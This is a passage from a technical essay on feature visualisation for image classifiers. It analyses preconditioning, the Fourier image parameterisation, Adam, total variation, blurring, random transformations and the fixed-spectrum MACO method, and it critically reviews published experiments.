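### A unit with one coarse and one fine wave

A linear unit that responds to only two waves, with weight 1 at 4 cycles and weight b at 64 cycles, has a gradient made up of those two waves with amplitudes 1 and b. Across photographs, the variance of a wave's coefficient is proportional to 1/16 at 4 cycles and 1/4,096 at 64 cycles, so the two waves contribute to the variance of the unit's response in proportion to 1/16 and b²/4,096.

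If b = 1, the coarse wave accounts for 256/257, or 99.6%, of that variance, so on photographs the unit is in effect a detector of the coarse wave. But plain gradient ascent from a blank image draws both waves at the same amplitude, which makes the ratio of fine to coarse amplitude 16 times what it is in a typical photograph. If distance is measured in natural standard deviations instead, the amplitudes are 1/16 for the coarse wave and 1/4,096 for the fine one. The fine wave is then 256 times fainter than the coarse one and practically invisible.

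If b = 16, both waves contribute equally to the response. Plain ascent draws the fine wave 16 times stronger than the coarse one. Taking the sign increases this imbalance, because the fine wave determines the sign at nearly every pixel and the coarse one almost disappears. With Σg, the coarse wave has amplitude 1/16 and the fine wave 16/4,096 = 1/256, so the fine wave is 16 times fainter.

That ratio of 16 matches the one in natural images, so both waves in the Σg image have the same size in standard deviations. They also contribute equally to its activation, at 1 × 1/16 and 16 × 1/256. More generally, each frequency's share of a Σg image's activation equals its share of the variance in a linear unit's response to photographs. The image therefore contains the frequencies in the right proportions, although a person looking at it may notice only the coarse wave.

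### Blurring the gradient

Researchers were blurring gradients before anyone described this as changing the distance between images. Blurring the gradient before each step multiplies its coefficient at each frequency f by a factor h(f) that falls with frequency. This is equivalent to steepest ascent with M equal to 1/h(f) at each frequency. In optimisation, any such rescaling of the gradient is called preconditioning. *Feature Visualization* credits gradient blurring to Øygard (2015), but *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (Baust, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) lists his method among those that blur the image itself.

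The difference matters over many steps. Baust and colleagues write out both procedures. If a program blurs only the gradient, each contribution to the image passes through the filter once. If it blurs the image after every step, a contribution made 50 steps ago has passed through 50 times. Take a wave that the filter multiplies by h and that receives the same gradient g at every one of T steps of size η. Its final amplitude is

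- Thηg if the program blurs the gradient,
- (h + h² + … + hᵀ)ηg if it blurs the image, which never exceeds ηg × h/(1 − h).

After 160 steps, a fine wave with h = 0.5 reaches an amplitude of 80ηg if the gradient is blurred, but only ηg if the image is blurred. For a coarse wave with h = 0.99, the amplitudes are about 158ηg and 79ηg. Blurring the image acts as a penalty because it limits how large fine detail can grow, whereas blurring the gradient only slows that growth, so fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps the same direction.

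A Gaussian blur can slow high-frequency changes to an image so much that it effectively prevents them. On a 224-pixel image, a blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels reduces a 64-cycle wave about 600 times more than a 4-cycle wave. It multiplies a 112-cycle wave by about three billionths, and no realistic number of steps makes up for that reduction.

Baust and colleagues proposed a gentler filter, which they derived from a distance. Pixel distance has no notion of smoothness, so they add a term for slopes. The inner product of two changes v and w becomes

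⟨v, w⟩ + γ⟨∇v, ∇w⟩,

where ∇v is the slope of v from one pixel to the next and γ sets how much slopes count. The steepest direction is then (Id − γΔ)⁻¹g, where Id is the identity and Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of second derivatives across and down the image. Mathematicians call this a Sobolev gradient. For a wave with f cycles across N pixels, it divides the coefficient of the gradient by 1 + γ(2πf/N)². At high frequencies this falls as 1/f², exactly like the natural covariance, while at low frequencies it is nearly constant.

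They tried both filters on the "king crab" class of VGG19. The Sobolev filter gave sharper images than the Gaussian one. When they smoothed only the gradient, the images contained only fine structure. Smoothing the image, or both the image and the gradient, also gave coarse structure, including people in the background holding the crab. Smoothing the gradient alone probably gave no coarse structure because the filters were only 11 pixels wide. They passed waves of up to about 10 cycles at almost full strength, so they did not favour the coarsest waves over slightly finer ones, whereas Σg would favour a 1-cycle wave over a 10-cycle wave by a factor of 100.

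Baust and colleagues also measured how much information the smoothing preserves. They recorded a late layer's activations for 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, synthesised images that reproduced those activations, and had a different network classify the synthetic images. For images made with VGG19, DenseNet121 classified 43.5% correctly when only the gradient had been smoothed and 13.8% when the image had been smoothed as well. For images made with DenseNet121, VGG19 classified 4.5% and 10.4% correctly, respectively. Fine detail that a viewer might take for noise thus seems to have helped the second network in one case and hindered it in the other, though the comparison lacks a version with no smoothing.

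Mordvintsev (2016) introduced a method that adapts to the gradient. It uses a Laplacian pyramid to split the gradient into frequency bands, each about an octave wide, then rescales every band to the same strength and adds the bands back together. Because every octave then has equal energy, the step has roughly the power spectrum of natural images. According to *Feature Visualization*, Mordvintsev found that this had a radical effect on images of single neurons, and Olah later reinterpreted it as gradient ascent with adaptive step sizes in a different basis. That reinterpretation led to the Fourier parameterisation.

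### The Fourier parameterisation

Preconditioning a gradient is equivalent to optimising a different set of numbers, as *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) points out. Write the image as x = Bz, where B is a fixed invertible matrix and z is the list of numbers to optimise. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Bᵀg. A plain step changes z by ηBᵀg, so the image changes by

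B × ηBᵀg = ηBBᵀg.

This is a preconditioned step with M⁻¹ = BBᵀ. To obtain Σg, B must be a square root of Σ, meaning that BBᵀ = Σ. Since Σ multiplies a wave of frequency f by 1/f², B can multiply it by 1/f.

The Fourier parameterisation therefore stores an image as Fourier coefficients z and multiplies each by a weight s = 1/f before turning them into pixels:

x = F⁻¹(s ⊙ z),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. The full procedure has six steps:

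1. Fill z with small random complex numbers, one for every frequency in each of three colour channels.
2. Multiply each coefficient by its weight s.
3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform to obtain three channels of pixels.
4. Mix the three channels into red, green and blue with a fixed 3 × 3 matrix, and apply a sigmoid function, which squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1.
5. Run the network on the image and backpropagate through all these operations to obtain the gradient with respect to z.
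6. Update z and return to step 2.

Each image in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 updates, with small random shifts, rotations and changes of scale between steps 4 and 5. The weights also affect the starting image. Random coefficients of equal size would produce static, but weighting them gives the image the spectrum of natural images, so it looks like soft clouds.

Lucid, the code library that accompanies the article, implements this procedure. ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, adapts Lucid's code for the weights, which for an image w pixels wide and h pixels high is

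s = √(wh) / max(f, 1/max(w, h))^p,

with f in cycles per pixel and p = 1. On a 224-pixel square image, the weight is 50,176 at 1 cycle per image and 448 at 112 cycles. The inverse transform divides by the number of pixels, also 50,176, which leaves weights of 1 and 1/112. The factor √(wh) thus makes the result independent of image size, and what remains is 1/f in cycles per image. The maximum in the denominator avoids dividing by zero for the constant part, which gets the same weight as a wave of 1 cycle.

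Two other libraries, Lucent and visual, also set p to 1 by default, which correctly matches the exponent of the amplitude spectrum. If the *power* of photographs fell as 1/f, the right value would be p = 0.5.

### Decorrelating colours

The Fourier transform removes correlations between positions but not between colours. In photographs, a pixel with a high red value usually has high green and blue values as well, because most variation is in brightness. If a program treats the three values as independent, it can easily produce saturated colours that are rare in photographs. As with frequencies, the program can correct this by measuring the covariance of the colours in the training set and taking steps in proportion to natural standard deviations.

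The mixing matrix in ryanholbrook's script shows how strong the effect is. Each column gives the amounts of red, green and blue that one optimised channel contributes:

| | Brightness | Red against blue | Green against red and blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Green | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Blue | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| Length of column | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

A change of 1 in the brightness channel therefore moves the image 3.6 times as far as the same change in the second channel and 7.5 times as far as in the third. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose recovers the covariance of the colours, which implies a correlation of 0.91 between red and green.

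*Feature Visualization* describes the matrix as a Cholesky factor, which would have zeros above the diagonal. The matrix in the script has no zeros there, and its name suggests a singular value decomposition. The choice makes no difference with plain gradient steps, because BBᵀ is the same covariance matrix either way, but it does with the optimiser that Lucid uses.

### The effect of Adam

That optimiser is Adam, which gives each parameter its own step size. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the gradient's square, then moves the parameter by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. A parameter whose gradient stays constant moves by the full learning rate at each step, whether the gradient is large or tiny.

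With plain gradient ascent on z, the weight s enters twice, once in the gradient with respect to z and once when z becomes an image, which gives the factor of 1/f² in Σg. Adam cancels the weight in the gradient because it divides the gradient by its typical size, which removes any constant factor. Every coefficient of z then moves by about the same amount, and the waves in the image change in proportion to 1/f.

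The table shows this for a flat gradient on a 224-pixel image and for the two-wave unit. Its last two columns give the amplitude of the fine wave relative to the coarse one.

| Type of step | Energy at 56–112 cycles, flat gradient | Fine wave, b = 1 | Fine wave, b = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, on pixels (g) | 75% | equal | 16 times stronger |
| Plain, on weighted coefficients (Σg) | 0.02% | 256 times fainter | 16 times fainter |
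| Adam, on weighted coefficients | 15% | 16 times fainter | 16 times fainter |
| Typical photograph | 15% | 16 times fainter | 16 times fainter |

When the gradient has a flat spectrum, Σg gives an image much smoother than a photograph, with 75% of its energy between 1 and 2 cycles. Σg gives the natural spectrum only if the gradient's amplitude rises in proportion to f, as it does for the ideal linear unit that uses all frequencies equally and has no weight decay. Adam gives the natural spectrum in both cases.

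Because of this robustness, Adam's picture of a linear unit doesn't show how much the fine wave matters. The picture is the same whether b is 0.01, 1 or 16. Adam also takes equal steps in the real and imaginary parts of each coefficient, which can shift a wave by up to an eighth of a cycle from the position that activates the unit most. These errors are probably smaller in a deep network, where the gradient changes with the image and can correct them.

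Under Adam, a coefficient moves further when its gradient is more consistent. Over 2,560 steps at Lucid's learning rate of 0.05, a coefficient whose gradient never changes sign moves by 128, while one whose gradient varies randomly typically moves by about 2.5. This may explain why Fel and colleagues measured an excess of high frequencies in a vision transformer despite the weights. If the gradients of some fine waves keep the same sign throughout, while the coarse waves soon settle, the fine waves keep growing and the spectrum becomes shallower than 1/f. Fel and colleagues say only that boosting low frequencies may stop working in very deep models.

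Adam also complicates the best-known comparison, between "naive" and preconditioned images. In Lucid's notebook for *Feature Visualization*, the noisy naive images come from running Adam on pixels with the same learning rate as the preconditioned ones, 0.05. Adam's first step on pixels is the learning rate times the sign of the gradient. This is the steepest step when distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel value, and it tends to add high frequencies. Adam may therefore explain part of the contrast by making the naive images worse. It can't explain all of it, since plain gradient ascent also gives noise. *Feature Visualization* itself warns that fair comparisons are hard because each method has its own best settings.

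### A Fourier basis without weights

If the benefit comes from the weights, removing them should remove the benefit, even if the program still optimises Fourier coefficients. For plain gradient ascent, this follows from algebra. Let z = Fx, with the Fourier transform F scaled so that it preserves distances. The gradient with respect to z is then Fg, and a step gives

z + ηFg = F(x + ηg).

These are the coefficients of the image that a plain step on pixels would have produced. The same holds for every later step, so the two programs generate identical images. Scaling F differently only multiplies the step size by a constant.

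Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) nevertheless credit the Fourier basis itself. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, they visualise units in three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and write that optimising in the frequency domain "inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts". But their algorithm has no frequency weights. It starts from random complex coefficients. At each of 1,000 steps, it applies the inverse transform, randomly shifts, rescales or rotates the image, and adds η times the gradient to the coefficients.

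This is plain gradient ascent, so by the argument above the basis has no effect. The random transformations do not change that conclusion, because they act on the image after the inverse transform and would do the same in a program that optimised pixels. Any smoothness Zhu and Cangelosi obtained must come from those transformations, or from something in their code that the published algorithm omits, such as weights or a different optimiser. They did not compare their images with pixel ascent under the same transformations.

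The same doubt applies to their interpretation of the transformer. They describe fine dots, lines and stripes in its first two layers and suggest that these units encode texture and the grid of patches. That may be right, but because the basis does not suppress high frequencies, some of those patterns could equally be the usual high-frequency noise.

Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam takes different steps in different orthonormal bases, because it adjusts each parameter separately. In an unweighted Fourier basis, however, it moves all coefficients by about the same amount, so the step has a flat spectrum. The Fourier basis is useful only because it reduces the covariance of photographs to one weight per coefficient.

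### Faster search or different image

Preconditioning does not change the activation that the program maximises. M⁻¹g is zero only where g is zero, so an image that is a peak under one distance is a peak under all of them. Olah and colleagues therefore ask whether preconditioning only makes the search reach the same peak sooner, or also changes which peak it reaches. They leave the question open and give one observation on each side. Ordinary gradient ascent seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is moving very slowly towards a similar result. But preconditioning also seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even when no other remedy is used.

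For a unit with a single peak, preconditioning can affect only the speed. Suppose that a unit's activation is

a = −½(x₄ − 1)² − ½(x₆₄ − 1)²,

where x₄ and x₆₄ are the amplitudes of the waves at 4 and 64 cycles. The peak has both amplitudes equal to 1, so the fine wave is far stronger there than in a photograph. Plain ascent approaches both values at the same rate. With Σg, the fine wave approaches 256 times more slowly, and when the coarse wave has reached 99% of its final amplitude, the fine one is at 1.8%. A researcher who stops at this point sees a clean, coarse pattern. One who waits 256 times as long sees the same picture as with plain ascent.

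The activation of the two-wave linear unit has no maximum if pixel values are unlimited. If they must stay between 0 and 1, the activation is highest when pixels are 1 where the gradient is positive and 0 where it is negative. For b = 16, that image is mostly fine noise, and any smoother image comes from a search that stopped before reaching the maximum.

When a function has several optima, preconditioning can change which one the optimisation reaches. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives a small example that minimises (x² − 1)² + (y² − 1)². This function has four equally good solutions, in which x and y are each either 1 or −1. The two variables agree in half of these solutions and differ in the rest. From a random start, ordinary gradient descent is equally likely to find either kind. Adding a shared parameter to both variables enlarges the set of starting points that lead to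 agreement.

If x and y are neighbouring pixels, similar values give a smooth image and differing values give a fine pattern. We can write x = u + s and y = v + s, and apply gradient descent to u, v and s. Compared with ordinary descent, this triples the speed of changes that move both pixels together relative to changes that move them apart. Starting from x = 0.5 and y = −0.1, ordinary descent with small steps ends at (1, −1), because each pixel goes to the nearer solution. With the shared parameter s, the first pixel pulls the second across zero, and the search ends at (1, 1), which is smooth and just as good a solution as (1, −1).

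*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports that style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, works well with VGG networks but usually badly with others. Optimising a scaled Fourier transform instead of pixels gave attractive results with a network that had previously failed. The article suggests that checkerboard patterns in the gradients of newer networks may make style transfer hard when optimising pixels. However, the successful version also used random transformations, and a better result after a limited number of steps is consistent with either answer to Olah and colleagues' question.

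The same is true of their observation that preconditioning alone reduces high-frequency patterns. A search that is only slower at high frequencies would also have fewer of these patterns when it stops. They also observed that ordinary ascent was still improving after very long runs, which shows that typical visualisations are unfinished. The two answers are hard to tell apart in an unfinished image, because its appearance depends on how quickly each wave changes. A more informative experiment would take a finished preconditioned image and continue with plain steps. If fine noise then appeared while the activation kept rising, the clean image would have been only a stage on the way to a noisy one.

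### The link with a Gaussian prior

For linear units, there is another justification for Σg that doesn't depend on when the search stops. Suppose that images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. The logarithm of an image's probability density is then −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant. An image that combines high activation with high probability maximises

gᵀx − ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x.

Setting the derivative to zero gives g = Σ⁻¹x, so x = Σg. A single preconditioned step from a blank image therefore produces, up to contrast, the best compromise between activating the unit and being probable. This image is also proportional to the average of all images from this distribution that give the unit a particular positive activation. In the two-wave example with b = 1, images that activate the unit strongly usually do so through their coarse wave, so the fine wave is nearly absent from the average.

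For non-linear units, the two methods are not equivalent, because the gradient depends on the image. The best compromise under the prior satisfies x = Σ∇a(x), with the gradient taken at the final image, so the prior limits fine detail permanently, as a penalty does. Preconditioned ascent stops only where ∇a(x) = 0, so the preconditioner delays fine detail without limiting it permanently. In the example with a single peak, the prior with variances 1/16 and 1/4,096 gives amplitudes of 1/17 and 1/4,097, while preconditioned ascent eventually brings both amplitudes to 1.

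The visualisation also cannot be interpreted as an average of the images that activate a unit. Many units respond to a pattern regardless of its position, such as a wave of 10 cycles in any phase. Half of the images that activate such a unit have a light stripe where the other half have a dark one, so their average is blank. Gradient ascent, with or without preconditioning, produces a clear wave in one phase, which is an example of what activates the unit.

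## Penalties, random transformations, fixed spectra and sums of resolutions

Preconditioning only delays fine detail. Other remedies change the objective. They subtract a penalty from the activation, or average the activation over random changes to the image. MACO keeps the activation but restricts the set of images, by fixing the amplitude of every wave. A recent method that builds the image from layers at many resolutions looks like a restriction too, although it only changes the path. These differences matter most in a very long run:

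| Remedy | What it changes | Fine detail after unlimited steps |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at every step | Objective | Stops growing at a level set by the penalty |
| Random shifts, rotations, scaling and noise | Objective | Only patterns that survive these changes |
| Fixed amplitudes (MACO) | Allowed images | Always the natural average |
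| Sum of resolutions | Path | No limit |

### Total variation

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used it to reconstruct a photograph from a network's activations. They searched for an image x that gives nearly the same activations as the photograph and also has a low value of

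R(x) = Σ [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^(β/2).

A second penalty, on the sixth power of the pixel values, kept brightness within a normal range. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) applies the same two penalties to activation maximisation.

The penalties are necessary because many different images give almost the same activations. Earlier work had shown that adding a little noise can give two unlike photographs nearly identical representations, which seems to contradict the finding that representations preserve most of a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconcile the two results by noting that the noise has a high-frequency structure that hardly ever occurs in natural images, so a search limited to natural-looking images will not find it.

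The exponent β determines how much an edge adds to the penalty. With β = 1, an edge of height 1 in a row of pixels adds 1, whether the brightness jumps between two pixels or rises gradually over ten. A pattern that alternates between 0 and 1 along a row of 224 pixels adds 223. The penalty therefore suppresses fine ripples and preserves single edges, but in practice it left bright spikes in the reconstructions. Mahendran and Vedaldi explain that strides and pooling make the activations depend on scattered sample points. In two dimensions, a spot adds its height times the length of its outline, so a very small spot reaches the required value at a sample point with the least penalty.

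With β = 2, the penalty for the sharp edge is still 1, but spreading the edge over ten pixels lowers it to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. This bias towards blurred edges removes the spikes but makes the picture look washed out. Exponents below 1 match the brightness differences in real photographs better than either value, but they make the spikes worse, so a penalty that fits photographs more closely can still produce a less realistic picture when the network samples the image unevenly.

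The case β = 2 is easy to describe in terms of waves. A wave of amplitude A with k cycles across N pixels contributes in proportion to

A² × 4 sin²(πk/N) ≈ A² (2πk/N)².

The penalty grows with the square of the frequency and the power of photographs falls with the same square, so every coefficient of a typical photograph contributes about equally to the penalty. The penalty is therefore equivalent to the Gaussian prior with covariance Σ, except that it is weaker at the very highest frequencies. For a linear unit, the best compromise between activation and penalty is again Σg.

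Total variation works less well for deep layers. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) reconstructs photographs from successive layers of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Total variation still gave noisy images from the fully connected layers near the output. Adjusting the weights of an untrained convolutional network that outputs the image, instead of adjusting the pixels directly, often gave recognisable images.

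### Blurring the image and the bilateral filter

For their study of fooling images, Nguyen and colleagues also made a more recognisable set by applying a Gaussian blur with a radius of 0.3 after every gradient step. They combined the blur with slightly shrinking all pixel values and setting the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero.

Blurring an image is itself a step of gradient descent on a penalty. Take a blur that replaces each pixel in a row by a fraction 1 − 2w of itself plus a fraction w of each neighbour. The new value is

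x_j + w(x_{j+1} − 2x_j + x_{j−1}),

which is exactly a descent step of size w/2 on the sum of squared differences, the β = 2 penalty. Other blurs correspond to other penalties. If a blur multiplies a wave's amplitude A by h and the program then adds the gradient step ηg, the result is

hA + ηg = A + η[g − (1 − h)A/η].

The bracket is the derivative of the difference between the activation and (1 − h)A²/(2η). The subtracted term is the scaled penalty on each Fourier component that *Feature Visualization* describes. Halving the step size η doubles this penalty. Nguyen and colleagues noticed this side effect: the strength of their blur did not depend on the learning rate, and the blurred images ended up far more regularised than the others.

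Under repeated blurring, fine waves soon level off, while coarse ones keep growing for much longer. The objective therefore determines the amount of fine detail in a blurred visualisation, but the amount of coarse structure still depends on when the program stops.

Penalising high frequencies also softens real edges. An edge is sharp only because its high-frequency waves have enough amplitude, and the penalty suppresses these waves whether they belong to an edge or to noise. Fel and colleagues object to blurring and total variation for this reason.

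The bilateral filter, which Tyka introduced to feature visualisation in 2016, averages each pixel with its neighbours, as a blur does, but gives little weight to neighbours of very different brightness. In the row (0.21, 0.19, 0.21, 0.79, 0.81, 0.79), it smooths the small ripples on each side and leaves the jump in the middle almost intact. *Feature Visualization* describes the filter as a slight improvement on blurring. It distinguishes edges from noise only by their contrast, so it keeps fine patterns once their contrast is high and removes faint texture that a unit may respond to.

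None of these methods organises the image as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues observe in their survey that hand-made penalties match only the local statistics of photographs. A visualisation of the "bell pepper" class may contain several shiny pieces scattered over the image instead of one pepper. The network may have learned only the pieces, or adding more pieces may be easier during optimisation than assembling a whole pepper.

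### Random shifts, rotations, scaling and noise

Transformation robustness replaces the activation a(x) with its average over randomly transformed copies of the image, E[a(τ(x))], where τ is a random shift, rotation or change of scale. A pattern that raises the activation only in one exact position adds little to this average. In practice, the program estimates the average from one or a few random transformations at each step.

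Shifts affect fine patterns first because moving an image by d pixels turns the phase of a wave by kd/N of a full cycle. On a 224-pixel image, a shift of 3 pixels turns a 4-cycle wave by a twentieth of a cycle and a 64-cycle wave by almost nine tenths. If every shift from −D to D pixels is equally likely, averaging multiplies a linear unit's gradient at k cycles by

sin((2D + 1)πk/N) / [(2D + 1) sin(πk/N)].

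For D = 8, the 4-cycle wave keeps 86% of its strength, while the 64-cycle wave keeps 3%. Random shifts thus have the same effect as blurring the unit's weights with a window 17 pixels wide.

This calculation assumes that the unit detects its pattern in one fixed place. The usual channel objective adds up the responses at all positions, and when a pattern moves, the next position responds instead. In a network without strides or pooling, random shifts would therefore hardly change the total. In a real network, they remove whatever is tied to the pixel grid. A network that halves its resolution five times processes the image in the same way every 32 pixels. In a linear version of such a network, the gradient of a channel contains only waves with a multiple of 7 cycles, and averaging over 32 successive shifts cancels all of them except the constant part. Random shifts therefore work well against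 noise from the backward pass but poorly against fine features that the network has learned, because detail that the channel detects survives the shifts.

Rotation and scaling constrain the image more than shifting does, because they change the pattern as well as its position. Turning the image by 5 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by 8.7 pixels, which is two and a half cycles of a 64-cycle wave but only a sixth of a cycle of a 4-cycle wave. Points near the centre barely move. Added noise leaves a linear unit's average activation unchanged, so it can only act through nonlinear layers, for instance by changing which pixel is the largest in a max-pooling block.

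*Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a general method for reducing high frequencies. Fel and colleagues report that deeper networks need more transformations, and larger ones. The 2017 method used about a dozen for networks such as VGG, but in their experience no number of transformations made it work on modern networks. This could be because the noise in modern networks comes mainly from learned features rather than the pixel grid, although they did not test that explanation.

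### Optimising only the phase

A stricter approach is to leave the activation alone and search a smaller set of images. One way is to train a generator network on photographs and optimise the code it takes as input, as Nguyen and colleagues did with a code of 4,096 numbers. The images look realistic, but it becomes hard to tell which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. MACO restricts the search with nothing more than an average spectrum, and relies on the phases to make the image recognisable, as in Oppenheim and Lim's experiments. The procedure of Fel and colleagues is:

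1. Average the amplitude of every frequency over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet. Call the result r. This is necessary only once.
2. Choose a starting phase φ for every frequency.
3. Compute the image x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}).
4. Cut out a random piece, on average 25% of the image, resize it, and add uniform noise of up to 0.1 in either direction.
5. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the phases, update the phases and return to step 3.

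They used 256 updates with NAdam, a variant of Adam. The method optimises half as many numbers as the Fourier parameterisation and has no penalty weight to tune.

For a single wave, the derivative with respect to its phase is proportional to

r |G| sin(γ − φ),

where |G| and γ are the amplitude and phase of the input gradient at that frequency. It vanishes when φ = γ, so for a linear unit every wave ends up with the gradient's phase and the natural amplitude. For the unit that responds to one wave of 4 cycles and one of 64 cycles, the fine wave is 16 times fainter than the coarse one, however strongly the unit responds to it. Adam on weighted Fourier coefficients has the same effect, but there it depends on the optimiser and here it is part of the definition.

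Frequencies that don't affect the unit also receive their natural amplitude. The derivative with respect to their phases is zero, so those phases keep their starting values. The finished picture of the two-wave unit would contain its two waves and a layer of cloudy texture made of all the other frequencies. MACO's optional transparency mask helps hide this texture. It averages the input gradients that the program already computes at each step and fades out the areas where they were weak.

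Fixing the amplitudes also fixes the autocorrelation C(d), the average product of two pixels at separation d, because C(d) depends only on the power spectrum if the image's edges wrap around. All MACO images made with the same r therefore have the same contrast (C(0) after subtracting the mean) and the same mean squared difference between neighbouring pixels (2[C(0) − C(1)]), so their β = 2 total variation penalties are also equal. The visualisations of a unit that detects clear sky and one that detects gravel must both have an average amount of detail, and the optimisation can change only where that detail appears.

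These equalities hold for the whole image, not for the crops passed to the network. Fel and colleagues made images 512 pixels wide. If the 25% refers to the side of the crop, a typical crop is 128 pixels wide and can hold at most 64 cycles. Enlarging it to 224 pixels would then leave most of the top octave empty, so random cropping would suppress fine detail independently of the fixed spectrum.

### How well MACO works

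Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier parameterisation by visualising 500 class logits in each of three networks: a standard vision transformer (ViT), a transformer that accepts patches of different sizes (FlexiViT), and a ResNetV2.

The visualisations were scored in three ways. The plausibility score is a visualisation's distance from the nearest photographs of the same class, measured in the network's hidden activations. FID compares the visualisations as a group with photographs, also using network activations. Lower is better for both. Transferability is the proportion of visualisations that a different network assigns to the intended class.

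| | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility distance, MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| Plausibility distance, Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| FID, MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| FID, Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| Transferability, MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| Transferability, Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

The transferability figures are averages over six other networks. MACO's advantage over the Fourier method is largest for ResNetV2. MobileNet, for example, recognised 93% of ResNetV2's MACO images and 36% of its Fourier images. The advantage is smallest for the standard transformer, whose excess of high frequencies had prompted the development of MACO.

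Plausibility and FID favour MACO almost by design, since both reward resemblance to photographs and MACO gives its images the spectrum of photographs. Transferability is more independent, because it tests the images on networks that were not used to make them. But it is biased against features that one network relies on and others lack, since a faithful picture of such a feature will transfer badly.

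Optimising pixels with the same ten transformations as the Fourier method gave plausibility scores within 6% of that method's on all three networks, and a slightly better FID on FlexiViT. The Fourier weights added little beyond the transformations on these networks.

MACO differed from the Fourier method in its transformations as well as its fixed amplitudes. An experiment on FlexiViT, in which Fel and colleagues removed one component after another, helps to separate the two:

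| | Plausibility distance | FID | Class logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.1 |
| Without the transparency mask | 618 | 208 | 5.1 |
| Also without random crops | 680 | 299 | 8.2 |
| Also without noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with transformations | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| Fourier without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

(The plausibility distances are on a different scale from those in the main comparison.)

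Within each method, more plausible images reach lower activations. Complete MACO reaches less than half the logit of the version without crops and noise. Fel and colleagues conclude that images close to natural ones do not necessarily maximise the logit, which agrees with the older finding that networks respond most strongly to images no one would recognise.

The table also shows that fixing the amplitudes achieves little by itself. Without any transformations, MACO is only 4% better than the Fourier method in plausibility and slightly worse in FID, and its logit is slightly lower, at 11.7 instead of 12.4. The large gain comes from combining fixed amplitudes with crops and noise. Complete MACO is better than the Fourier method with its transformations on all three measures, including the logit. The table doesn't include the Fourier method with MACO's crops and noise, which would show how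 much of the gain depends on the fixed spectrum.

### Whether people understand the network better

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the images help people predict what a network will do. They recruited 191 participants online and excluded 17 who performed significantly below chance, leaving 174. In each trial, a participant saw two copies of a photograph with a square covering a different part of each, and chose the copy that would activate a given unit more. One square covered the part whose removal lowered the activation most. The other covered a different object or another part of the same object. Each participant completed 57 trials on 19 class logits in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer).

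The position of the second square matters. In a pilot with 42 people, it was placed where it left the activation highest, which was often on the background. Participants who saw no visualisations were then right in 83% of trials, so visualisations had little room to improve accuracy.

In the main study, one group saw no visualisations, one saw images from the 2017 Fourier method, and two saw MACO images, with or without the transparency mask. Compared with no visualisations, MACO raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.92 without the mask and by 0.69 with it. Someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would then be right about 79% or 75% of the time, respectively. Both MACO groups also did significantly better than the Fourier group, which did not differ significantly from the group that saw no visualisations. The reported differences imply that the Fourier images raised the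 log-odds by about 0.26, which would give 66% in the same example, so the 2017 method may still have a small benefit.

Fel and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that MACO helps people understand deeper models. The transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict. But their statistical model assumes that each kind of image helps equally with every network. A model without this assumption fitted almost as well, scoring 11,482 against 11,481 (lower is better), so the study provides little evidence about whether MACO is especially useful for deep networks.

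All the units were class logits, such as "broccoli" or "cowboy boot", so a participant who recognises broccoli in the visualisation can solve the task by checking which square hides the broccoli. A control group shown only the class name would have tested whether the images convey anything more. Without one, the experiment is good evidence that MACO makes classes easier to recognise, but weaker evidence that it reveals how the network detects them.

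### Fixed amplitudes in later work

A natural spectrum does not guarantee a recognisable picture. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to visualise the six neurons that contributed most to a classification, and checked whether the classifier gave the synthetic image the same label as the original photograph. The labels matched in 92% of cases for a ResNet-50 but only 11% for a vision transformer. When they maximised features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons, the transformer's figure rose to 99% and the ResNet's fell to 83%. The spectral constraint was the same throughout, so the transformer's poor result came from the choice of unit. Transformer visualisations may likewise be hard to read partly because single neurons mix several features.

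*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) used MACO for the opposite purpose, to produce an image that is "empty" for a given network. The phases were adjusted until the activations just before the network's final layer were as close to zero as possible. Such an image can supply the replacement pixels in deletion tests of saliency maps. The empty images varied greatly between networks, which shows how much freedom the phases leave even when the amplitudes are fixed.

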